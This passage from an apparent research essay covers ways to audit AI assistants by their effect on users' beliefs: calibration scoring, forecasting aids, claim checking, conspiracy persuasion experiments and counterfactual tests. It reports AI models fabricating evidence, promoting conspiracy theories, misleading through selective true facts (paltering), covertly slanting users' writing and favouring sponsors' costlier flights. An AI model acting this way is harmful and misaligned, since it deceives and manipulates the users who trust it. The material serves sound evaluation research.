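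The ranking could easily flip, as an invented example shows. Suppose deferential users have a Brier score of 0.02 when the AI is right and 0.80 when it is wrong, while sceptical users have 0.10 and 0.60. Deferential users do slightly better overall if the AI is right 75% of the time (0.215 against 0.225), but sceptical users do better if it is right 65% of the time (0.275 against 0.293).

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers answered up to 48 questions each. They gave a credence at the start, after reading GPT-4's answer, and after about 20 minutes of online research. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, which is the confirmation bias in the paper's title. Their final accuracy was about 73 to 74%, compared with 73% for a separate group of ten people who did the research without any AI. Ten people is too few to show that the AI was useless, but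 two of the ten beat all 106 freelancers, and two did worse than nearly all the freelancers. Perhaps reading the AI's answer first brings both strong and weak researchers closer to the AI's own accuracy.

People revise their credences by widely varying amounts. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. Participants then saw an AI's verdict that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and could revise their answer. Across the 60,252 usable pairs of credences, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, well short of the AI's 76.3%.

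Participants moved an average of 7 points toward the AI, but judged by Bayes' rule, those who started near 50% moved too little and those who started near zero moved too far. The AI said "over" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under, so that verdict should multiply a participant's odds that someone is over 21 by about 2.8. This would take a participant from 45% to about 69%, but those who started between 40% and 50% moved only about 8 points. It would take a participant from 2.5% to about 7%, but those who started at 10% or below, and averaged 2.5%, went to 31.8%. This benchmark assumes that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's and that the starting credences were sensible. Many probably weren't, in which case the large revisions may have improved those participants' estimates. Telling half the participants how accurate the AI was made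 little difference to how they revised.

### A badly calibrated display that helped

People who use a well-calibrated AI often don't end up well calibrated themselves. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people's confidence in the answers of several older models was much worse calibrated than the models' own internal confidence. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the answers too much.

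*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and judged how likely each was to be a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 images and saw the correct answer after each, then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they took a test without seeing correct answers or AI predictions.

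The AI was right about 94% of the time, and three groups saw its predictions in different forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated how often it was right. Another saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the label, "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the overcautious display improved people's calibration. The reliability term fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw it and stayed at about 0.065 in the other two groups. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points in all three groups, and resolution didn't improve detectably more in the group with the overcautious display than in the others.

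At the start, people gave almost half of their answers with high confidence (10% or lower, or 90% or higher), although they were right only about 69% of the time. They seem to have copied the lower confidence of the cautious display without learning which cells were hard to classify. Shifting all their answers toward 50% was enough to improve their calibration, which Murphy's decomposition shows as better reliability with little relative gain in resolution.

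By the users' scores alone, a display that understated the AI's certainty was better than an accurate one. The paper warns that this doesn't justify covertly misreporting a model's confidence. That seems right, since B's users also ended up nearer the truth because B told them something false. The benefit may be limited to overconfident beginners, and the researchers tested it only within the same session.

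### Forecasting with an assistant

Forecasts suit this kind of scoring because people can't look up the answer when they state their confidence. For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 1,152 people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities for the end of the year, such as the dollar's value in roubles and the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea. Some used GPT-4 Turbo with instructions based on the habits of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Others used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasting help.

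Both assistants made people 24 to 28% more accurate than the control group, even though one was deliberately given bad habits. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the experiment doesn't isolate why the biased assistant helped. Perhaps it still supplied useful facts, or a sensible number to start from. Participants gave single numbers, scored by their distance from the outcome, so the main result doesn't show whether the overconfident assistant made its users overconfident.

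Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, used Brier scores in a pilot where 77 people, working in teams of three, gave individual forecasts on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Ming sorted the participants with AI access by how they had used it.

| Forecasters | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
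| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone, average | – | 0.055 |

The 42 AI users score about 0.136 on average, only slightly better than people without AI, but almost none of them scored near that average. The nine who used the AI to check their guesses did worse than if they had answered 50% to everything, which fits the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues found. This evidence is weak because two of the groups are tiny, teammates can influence one another, and Ming identified the styles of AI use afterwards, so the people who reasoned well with the AI may have been better at this sort of task anyway.

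The standard for such comparisons has also risen. *ForecastBench* (2024) reported Brier scores of 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best AI. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Users of an assistant built on such a system could forecast considerably better with its help and still score much worse than if they had copied its forecasts.

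### An audit, step by step

An auditor could combine the best parts of these designs as follows.

1. Choose the claims before testing the assistant. Start from questions that real users ask, turn them into statements with checkable answers, and make about half of them true. Include some events that will resolve a few weeks later, which the AI can't have memorised. Include enough claims that the assistant gets wrong to show how users cope with its errors, and estimate how often it errs in ordinary use so that the results can be reweighted. Claims with no answer key need a different kind of test, one that doesn't require a known truth.

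2. Ask for a first credence and pay for honesty. Kovach and colleagues used a slider with no starting position, so as not to suggest an answer. They then picked one credence at random, equally likely to come from before or after the AI's advice, and gave the participant a $6 bonus with a probability of one minus the squared error. A fixed prize matters because people who dislike risk would drift toward 50% if their cash payment varied with the score.

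3. Randomly assign people to the assistant, to a search engine or to no help, and give every group the same time. Record what the assistant answers when the auditor asks it directly, since copying those answers is another useful baseline.

4. Ask for the credences again. For each group, subtract the average Brier score after from the average before, then subtract the control group's improvement from that of the assistant's users. Report reliability and resolution alongside the total, with separate results for the claims the assistant got right and wrong.

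5. Retest everyone some weeks later without AI, including the control group. Repeat some of the old claims to see whether the beliefs lasted, and add new ones on the same subjects to see how well people judge alone.

The payment in the second step gives participants only a weak incentive to report their exact confidence. Someone who is 70% confident in a claim has a 79% chance of the $6 bonus if they report 70%, for an expected payment of $4.74. Reporting 80% instead lowers the expected payment by only six cents. Kovach and colleagues cite earlier work in which detailed information about such payments led to less truthful reports, so they told participants only that honesty would maximise their chances of the bonus and offered the details afterwards.

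Other rewards can undo a scoring rule's incentive to report honestly. A prize for the most accurate person encourages extreme forecasts, since a cautious one rarely comes first. To reduce this problem, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues drew three winners at random from the ten best forecasters. Recchia and colleagues offered some of their freelancers $15 per correct answer, which encourages research but pays the same whether someone reports 60% or 95% confidence. Lovén and colleagues show that adding any reward that varies with the report itself breaks strict properness. For example, if an auditor subtracted the squared error from a payment but added 0.1 times the stated credence, people would maximize their expected payment by reporting five percentage points above their real belief.

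Measuring one person's calibration takes many judgments. A user who reports 90% confidence in each of 20 claims, but has only an 80% chance of being right about each, will still get 18 or more right about one time in five, and so look perfectly calibrated or even underconfident. The blood-cell experiment used 100 judgments per person before the AI and 120 after. With fewer claims, an auditor can pool people to estimate a group's calibration, as long as the analysis allows for repeated answers from the same person and to the same question. However, pooling can hide miscalibration when some people are overconfident and others are underconfident.

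The clearest omission from these experiments is delayed retesting. In the drug example, D's users would do well on both an immediate test and a later test of the same claim. Their habit of not checking could show only on new questions or when D made mistakes. Even then, a credence of 50% doesn't show whether a person would rather say "I don't know". Other researchers measure that willingness directly.

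### What the choice of rule values

All proper rules encourage honesty, so the choice between them depends on which mistakes matter most. People often act once their credence passes a threshold, perhaps 10% for seeing a doctor about a symptom or 95% for agreeing to an irreversible operation. The Brier score weights all thresholds from 0 to 100% equally, while the logarithmic score puts much more weight on those near the ends. The logarithmic score therefore makes sense where the difference between 99% and 99.9% matters, as it can with drug interactions. For most everyday questions, it lets a few rash answers dominate the result. Analysts often cap extreme credences to avoid infinite scores, but choosing the cap is also a value judgment, because the maximum penalty is 4.6 with a cap of 99% and 6.9 with a cap of 99.9%.

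Both rules penalize confident error more than ignorance. Suppose one assistant refuses to answer and leaves its users at 50%, while another always leaves them 99% sure. The second scores better only if it is right more than about 75% of the time under the Brier score, or about 85% under the logarithmic score.

Ignorance can be better than false confidence, because a person who knows that they don't know can look something up or wait, while a person who is sure of a falsehood usually won't. But some decisions can't wait, and doing nothing may be the more dangerous choice. For someone deciding whether to call an ambulance, a false alarm and false reassurance have very different consequences, yet the Brier score penalizes 90% confidence in either mistake equally. An auditor can weight errors on true and false claims separately, but simply multiplying the two kinds of squared error by different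 amounts would give people a reason to misreport their confidence. It is safer to pay people according to the ordinary Brier score and calculate the harm from their resulting decisions afterwards.

Weighting whole questions is easier, because the scoring rule stays proper at any weight as long as the weight doesn't depend on the participant's answer. Participants may put more effort into questions that count more, but they would arguably do the same outside the study.

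## When every statement is true and the belief is still wrong

Scoring beliefs is slow and expensive because it takes hundreds of participants. A company can check what the AI said much more cheaply, using stored conversations. Relying on that check assumes that accurate statements lead to accurate beliefs. They often do, but experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that the exceptions can be substantial.

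### How automated claim checking works

One language model extracts the factual claims from the AI's messages, leaving out opinions and advice. A second model searches the web and rates each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Researchers then average the ratings or count how many fall below a cutoff.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, rated 466,769 claims this way. To validate the ratings, they hired two professional fact-checkers to check 198 messages. The fact-checkers' scores for each message correlated with the model's at 0.84, and their counts of checkable claims at 0.87. These correlations are good, but they probably overstate the agreement a little. The team picked messages spread evenly across the range of accuracy, and correlations tend to be higher in such a sample than among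 ordinary messages, most of which are fairly accurate.

Averaging accuracy ratings can hide the one claim that matters. Suppose assistant B makes ten statements about the drug. Nine are true and get a rating of 95 each, and the checker correctly gives the invented trial a 0. The average is still a fairly high 85.5, although the users' new belief rests on the trial. Auditors should look at each false claim and assess how much of the argument depends on it.

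Splitting a text into separate claims also discards the connections between them. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took summaries of books and television episodes and rearranged the events so that causes and effects seemed to change places. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The rearranged version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence. FActScore, a well-known method that checks one small fact at a time, scored 50.5 at telling accurate versions from rearranged ones, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A model that read each text as a whole scored only 64.2. Zheng and colleagues improved on the claim-by-claim methods by also checking the order of events, but that doesn't help when a text misleads by leaving something out.

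*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives a more general reason for such failures. A claim's soundness depends on its meaning, but a sound claim can still mislead because readers often infer more than the words support.

### More claims, more persuasion, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They instructed each model to persuade the participant of a set position, using one of eight strategies, and compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the participant's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

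Strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation across strategies was 0.76, with a very wide interval of 0.05 to 0.99. But the same pattern appeared when the models and their training varied, and the number of claims explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

Overall, the claims averaged 77 out of 100, and 81% of them scored above 50, the team's cutoff for accuracy. However, the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

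| Change to the model | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing, from at least 12 draft replies, the one predicted to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Further training on successful persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use fabricated information (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

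The facts-and-evidence strategy also reduced accuracy. Under it, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the conditions that the team predicted would persuade most, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is roughly six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

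The evidence suggests that the falsehoods did not do the persuading. Ordering Llama to fabricate produced more inaccurate claims but no more persuasion. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones. A low accuracy score shows that an assistant is unreliable, but not that its errors caused the belief change.

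### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Most of those issues were matters of opinion, so the experiments couldn't show whether people ended up with true or false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured both claims and beliefs in four studies with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who gave it a credence between 25% and 75% took part. They then chatted with a model that the researchers had instructed, at random, to argue for or against the theory. An automated check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so moving toward a theory nearly always meant moving away from the truth.

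The first three studies used versions of GPT-4o. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in Studies 1 and 2 but required it to be accurate in Study 3.

| Study | Belief change when arguing for | Belief change when arguing against | Average claim rating, for | Average claim rating, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 65.0 | 77.2 |
| 2: standard model | +11.9 | −12.9 | 67.5 | 87.0 |
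| 3: standard model, accuracy instruction | +4.55 | −11.0 | 85.6 | 89.9 |

When the model was free to lie, it persuaded people of true and false claims about equally well. Participants started near the middle of the scale, with similar room to move either way, so this comparison is cleaner than the quiz Schoenegger and colleagues used, where people already knew most of the answers. In Study 1, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a 1-point advantage for debunking the theories to a 4-point advantage for promoting them. In Study 2, it runs from a 3.6-point advantage for debunking to a 1.7-point advantage for promoting. A large average advantage for the truth therefore looks unlikely, at least in a single chat of five or six minutes.

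Debunking and promotion differed in a way the averages don't show. In Study 1, debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far and produced more small changes. Promotion seems to have convinced many people that the theory might have some truth to it, whereas debunking led a smaller number to abandon it.

Participants did not think less of the AI when it misled them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the promoting model's arguments at 4.11 and the debunking model's at 3.84. They also found the promoting model more informative and collaborative, and about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI in general rose more after the misleading conversations. Costello and colleagues suggest that people liked the promoting model partly because it agreed with something they already half believed. The results of Study 2 were similar.

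After rating the theory a second time, participants who had heard the case for it read a notice that the AI had probably given them false claims. They then talked to a fresh model that rebutted those claims one by one. In Study 1 their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. So the new beliefs weren't hard to shift, but the conditions were close to ideal, and nobody provides them for people who talk to a chatbot at home. The correction came within minutes, from a model that had the whole transcript and the first model's instructions.

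Study 4 tested four newer models on 1,272 people, again with permission to invent evidence.

| Model arguing for the theory | Belief change | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 complied with the instruction in only 21.4% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others. Among the three models that mostly complied, the one with the smallest share of false claims had the largest estimated effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that more false claims mean more persuasion. When arguing against the theories, the same three models reduced belief by 17 to 25 points.

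Truth had its clearest advantage in what people said they would share. Participants drafted social media posts about their theory before and after the chat, and rated how likely they would be to share each one. Debunking cut the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 points. The largest increase from promotion was 8.8 points, with Claude, and it was not statistically significant. The posts were hypothetical, but the result suggests people are more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they come to believe.

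### Misleading people with accurate claims

The accuracy instruction in Study 3 worked well as measured by fact-checking. It cut the share of claims promoting a theory that were rated false (below 40 out of 100) from 22.8% to 5.9%. Belief in the theories still rose by 4.55 points (95% interval 2.5 to 6.6).

This average understates how much belief rose when the model argued for the theory as instructed. In 14.8% of the conversations it failed to do so, often because it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by nearly 8 points in the others to give the overall average of +4.55. That is about two thirds of the rise without the accuracy instruction. Debunking was roughly as effective with the instruction as without it, so requiring accuracy did favour the truth, but much of the misleading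 effect remained.

The claim ratings barely show this. The model promoting conspiracy theories under the accuracy instruction averaged 85.6, and the standard model debunking them in Study 2 averaged 87.0. An auditor with only these two numbers would consider the models about equally good, even though the first raised belief in mostly false theories and the second reduced it by 12.9 points.

Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements. A model can stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put true claims side by side so that they imply a false conclusion. For example, it could write that governments have secretly experimented on their own citizens and that aircraft leave long white trails, without mentioning that the trails are condensation. The truth of each claim, which Costello and colleagues call local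 truth, may be only weakly related to the global truth of the conclusion.

They support this account with the quarter of conversations in each study that had the most accurate claims, where belief in the theories also rose, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in Studies 1, 2 and 3. This makes paltering a plausible explanation, but doesn't prove that it explains the whole effect. Conversations in Study 3 contained about 12 checkable claims each, so a false rate of 5.9% means roughly 0.7 false claims per conversation. An argument can depend on a single false claim, as B's depends on the invented trial. A stronger test would include only conversations in which human fact-checkers found no false claims.

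### What does the work in a debunking conversation

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out what makes debunking work. The 1,290 participants in their first experiment, unlike those above, mostly believed their theory firmly; their average credence was 82%.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
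|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| The researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI uses no evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly weakened the effect. In it, the AI made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the others, and used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy instead. In a second experiment, with 903 people, the standard conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points and a single tailored message by 11.8. A chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, reduced it by 1.4.

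The experiments could reliably detect only large differences, of about six or seven points in the first one, so rapport or length may still contribute something. This limit also explains an apparent conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that making more claims persuades people more. The shorter replies contained 8.5 fewer claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would weaken the effect by only about 2.6 points, which is probably too small for this experiment to detect. The last version removed reasoning and sources along with facts, so the result doesn't show that facts alone are enough.

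If evidence is what changes the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories, they are more responsive to it than their reputation suggests. But in experiments where models promoted conspiracy theories, the models also persuaded people with what looked like facts, and participants apparently couldn't tell which ones were false or selective. So even when an assistant persuades people by presenting evidence, we need to know whether the evidence was real and fairly selected before we can call it informing.

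### Which facts a fair answer must include

In the drug example, claim checking catches B, provided averaging doesn't hide the invented trial. It also treats E better than the accuracy scores do, because E's statements about the trials are true and only a flat assertion that the drug works would count against it. A, C and D also pass. To catch C, an auditor has to check what it left out.

One approach is to ask judges to label paltering directly. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used an AI judge to label conversations in which an assistant helped people choose a product. Among four kinds of empty or misleading language, including claims made without evidence, paltering had the strongest association with bad purchases after the assistant was trained with rewards for user satisfaction. But when people applied the labels, they agreed with one another only slightly better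 than chance (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The AI judge matched the majority in most cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the people agreed. It's unclear whether the cases with less agreement had a right answer.

A list of facts makes the standard explicit. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave models six facts about something like a health plan, three favourable and three unfavourable, and asked for a summary. In one version the instructions were neutral, and in the other the model worked for an organisation that wanted, say, more enrolments. Their selection score is

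$$\text{selection} = \frac{\text{favourable facts included}}{\text{favourable facts listed}} - \frac{\text{unfavourable facts included}}{\text{unfavourable facts listed}}$$

A score of 0 means equal coverage and 1 means the answer includes everything favourable and nothing unfavourable. If the unfavourable trial is on the list, A scores 0 and C scores 1.

Across 160 scenarios and 12 model configurations, the organisation's goal barely affected this score. Models included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts under neutral instructions and 98.5% when given a goal to promote. The goal had more effect on the order and wording of the facts. In one summary, a family's maximum yearly cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900". But six short facts fit easily into a summary, so there was little need to omit any. An ordinary answer about a drug can include only a small part of the relevant evidence, so the choice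 of facts probably matters more there.

Someone also has to decide which facts go on the list. Giannouris and colleagues kept a fact if it could plausibly affect the recipient's decision, so the right list depends on the recipient. A rare effect on the kidneys is a detail to most patients but decisive for a few. The score also counts every missing fact equally, although *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) notes that losing a caveat or a piece of counterevidence can make an account misleading even when much of the rest survives.

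A less arbitrary test is to use Bayes' rule to estimate how far the missing fact would have moved a sensible reader. C's users ended at 70%, or odds of 7:3. Suppose the unfavourable trial's results were 0.4 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. Including the trial would have brought the users down to 48%, so omitting it left them 22 points higher. A weaker finding with a ratio of 0.95 would have moved them by only about one point, and a fair answer could surely leave it out. But ten such findings, if independent, would together bring the users down to 58%. A rule that permits every small omission would therefore let an assistant create a 12-point distortion from omissions that each look harmless.

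People will still argue about the ratios in this test and how many points of distortion to tolerate, especially where the facts are political. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) found that models failed on contested history mainly through omission and euphemism, such as describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". It also counted false balance as a failure. An answer can mislead by including a weak objection as well as by omitting a strong one, so requiring assistants to mention every counterargument would replace omission with false balance.

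Other researchers avoid writing a list by comparing whole impressions. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model describe what a reader would understand from a news headline and image, and then from the full article. If the two descriptions differed substantially, they labelled the preview misleading. Human judges mostly agreed with the labels, but the team had kept only clear cases on which two models gave the same verdict. Even on these cases, a standard 8-billion-parameter model caught 42% of the misleading previews, and one with 235 billion parameters caught 76%. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) proposes altering a chosen fact in the source and measuring whether this changes how well the source supports the summary. If the support doesn't change, the summary probably left that fact out.

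Both methods need a source more complete than the answer. A news article can be that source for its own headline. For a drug, the source would have to be something like a full review of the trials. If the reviewers also missed the unfavourable trial, neither method would reveal that C had omitted it.

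## Changing the answer to see whether belief follows the facts

An auditor who can't list everything a fair answer should contain can still ask what the assistant would have told people if the drug had been useless. If the assistant would have said the same thing, its users' belief in the drug doesn't depend on whether the drug works, even if they happen to be right.

### Nozick's conditions for knowledge

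The philosopher Robert Nozick built a theory of knowledge on this idea in 1981. Barrington, in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, sets out Nozick's four conditions for a person to know a claim:

1. The claim is true.
2. The person believes it.
3. If the claim were false, the person would not believe it.
4. If the claim were true, the person would believe it.

The third condition, *sensitivity*, concerns situations in which the claim is false but which are otherwise as close as possible to the real one. The fourth, *adherence*, concerns nearby situations in which the claim is still true but other details differ. Without adherence, an assistant could do well by never endorsing any drug. Its users would avoid believing that useless drugs work, but they would also not learn which drugs do work.

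Nozick himself raised a difficult case, in which a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed he was well. Yet she surely knows that he is. Nozick's solution was to hold the method fixed. If the grandson had been ill and she had looked at him, she would have noticed. But Barrington points out that Nozick gave no principled way to decide what counts as the same method. The grandmother's method could be eyesight in general, looking at this grandson, or watching him run around. If the method is described so narrowly that it includes the evidence itself, the evidence can't change and no belief passes the test.

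Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, mainly because it seems to let people know that they have hands but not that they aren't handless victims of a perfect illusion, since such victims would believe they weren't. Alspector-Kelly repeats a more everyday counterexample in *Epistemic Closure*. You know that the ice cubes you left in a glass on a hot patio four hours ago have melted, although you would believe this even if someone had secretly put the glass in the fridge. Tracking the truth isn't enough for knowledge either. Barrington imagines a patient who trusts a thoroughly discredited medical test that, by an extraordinary coincidence, is accurate. The patient's belief follows the facts, but the patient had no good reason to trust the test.

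An auditor needs a warning sign, not a definition of knowledge, so cases about brains in vats matter little. The problem of how to define a person's method of forming beliefs matters more. Suppose an assistant always recommends its sponsor's drug, and this year the sponsor makes the best one. Whether users' belief that the drug is best follows the facts depends on whether we define their method as "asking this assistant" or "asking this assistant while that company is paying".

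The auditor also has to decide what else would have been different if the drug had been useless. Usually the trials would have gone worse. In E's case, though, the drug *is* useless and the trials made it look good, so E's users fail Nozick's conditions because they believe something false. Changing the evidence, instead of whether the drug works, treats E more fairly. An auditor can also do this in practice, by giving the assistant rewritten trial reports.

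Suppose the rewritten reports count as strongly against the drug as the real ones do in its favour. Sensible users who start at 40% should then fall to 16%, because their odds of 2:3 are divided by 3.5 instead of multiplied by it.

| Assistant | Users' credence with the real evidence | With the evidence reversed | Response to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D and E | 70% | 16% | 54 points |
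| B and C | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

A and D cause *truth-tracking* belief changes, meaning that the beliefs would have moved the other way if the facts had been different. E also followed its evidence, which turned out to be misleading. B would have invented its trial and C would have looked for favourable facts whatever the truth about the drug. A real version of C would probably have less influence if the drug were useless, because it would have fewer favourable facts to choose from.

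### Two measurements

Counterfactual experiments on real assistants mostly take one of two forms. The first changes the answer while the facts stay fixed. Researchers randomly give people an answer for or against a claim, then compare the two groups' average credences:

$$F = \bar c_{\text{for}} - \bar c_{\text{against}}$$

The result, $F$, measures how far people follow the assistant. The second form changes something irrelevant to the facts, such as who sponsors the assistant. The researchers ask the same question many times with and without the sponsor, and compare the share of answers, $a$, that support the claim:

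$$I = a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}$$

If the sponsor makes no difference, $I$ is zero. A study of many questions should also report the average absolute value of $I$, since biases in opposite directions would otherwise cancel out. Models' answers vary by chance, so the researchers should compare that figure with the gap between two batches run under identical conditions.

The sponsor's effect on average credence is $F \times I$. If a share $a$ of users get a favourable answer, the average credence across all users is $\bar c_{\text{against}} + aF$, and the sponsor changes $a$ by $I$. This calculation assumes that a favourable answer is equally persuasive with or without a sponsor.

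| Invented assistant | Credence after an answer for / against | $F$ | Favourable answers with / without sponsor | $I$ | Sponsor's effect on belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, impartial | 80% / 20% | 60 | 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Trusted, biased | 80% / 20% | 60 | 90% / 40% | 50 | 30 |
| Distrusted, biased | 55% / 45% | 10 | 90% / 40% | 50 | 5 |

All differences are in percentage points. The first two assistants have the same $F$, although only one of them favours its sponsor. Patients who follow a good doctor would also produce a high $F$, so on its own $F$ measures trust, or credulity if the trust is undeserved. D's users would score very high because they accept whatever verdict D gives.

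*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI's judgement. They changed their answer in 32.7% of trials when the AI disagreed and in 0.3% when it agreed. This is a clear sign that people followed the AI, but whether following it was sensible depends on how often it was right.

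In another experiment, people could see for themselves that the AI was wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes a task in which people classified grids by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave wrong advice about grids that were 60% dark. People misclassified 35% of these grids with the AI's advice and 4% without it. This is closer to credulity, but we can tell only by comparing people's answers with the correct ones.

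### Writing assistants with an opinion

An assistant can also present a point of view without being asked a question. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two thirds of them had a writing assistant, built on the early model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. Without telling the writers, the researchers had instructed it to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other. The rest wrote without help.

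In a later survey, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19 in the other direction, so $F$ was about 0.4 standard deviations. Laziness doesn't seem to explain this, since people accepted whole sentences from the assistant only 11.5% of the time. Most people didn't notice the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with it, and 30% of those who disagreed, said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced.

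The assistant may have influenced people by giving them arguments they hadn't considered. Jakesch and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation, because the writing differed from the first sentence instead of changing gradually, but they acknowledge that they can't identify the mechanism.

A follow-up paper in *Science Advances* tested this explanation more directly in two experiments with 2,582 people in total, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty, standardised testing and voting by felons among the topics. Attitudes again moved toward the AI's position, and most people noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them.

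The researchers also showed some people similar suggestions as static text, which influenced them less than the writing assistant did. The content was much the same, so the extra influence must have come from how the assistant delivered it. Information alone therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, but this doesn't prove manipulation, because people may think harder about an argument when it appears in the middle of their own sentence. Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text.

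The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. Warnings may work better when people can check the AI's answers. In the experiment with the grids, participants warned about AI errors still misclassified 32% of the 60% dark grids while using the AI. But in a second phase, which measured how much of the bias carried over, they misclassified 15%, compared with 24% for people who weren't warned and 6% for people who had never used the AI. These participants could check an answer by counting the dark cells, but people have no comparable way to check whether an argument about the death penalty has misled them.

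### Changing the sponsor

The second measurement doesn't need human participants, because researchers can compare an assistant's answers directly. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) had 12 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking site sponsored by three randomly chosen airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a comparable schedule for $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%.

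It is hard to see why an impartial assistant would choose the more expensive flight. When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average fell to 1.0%. If the models would have answered roughly the same way without a sponsor, $I$ is about 46 points. The models evidently had the information they needed to make the better recommendation.

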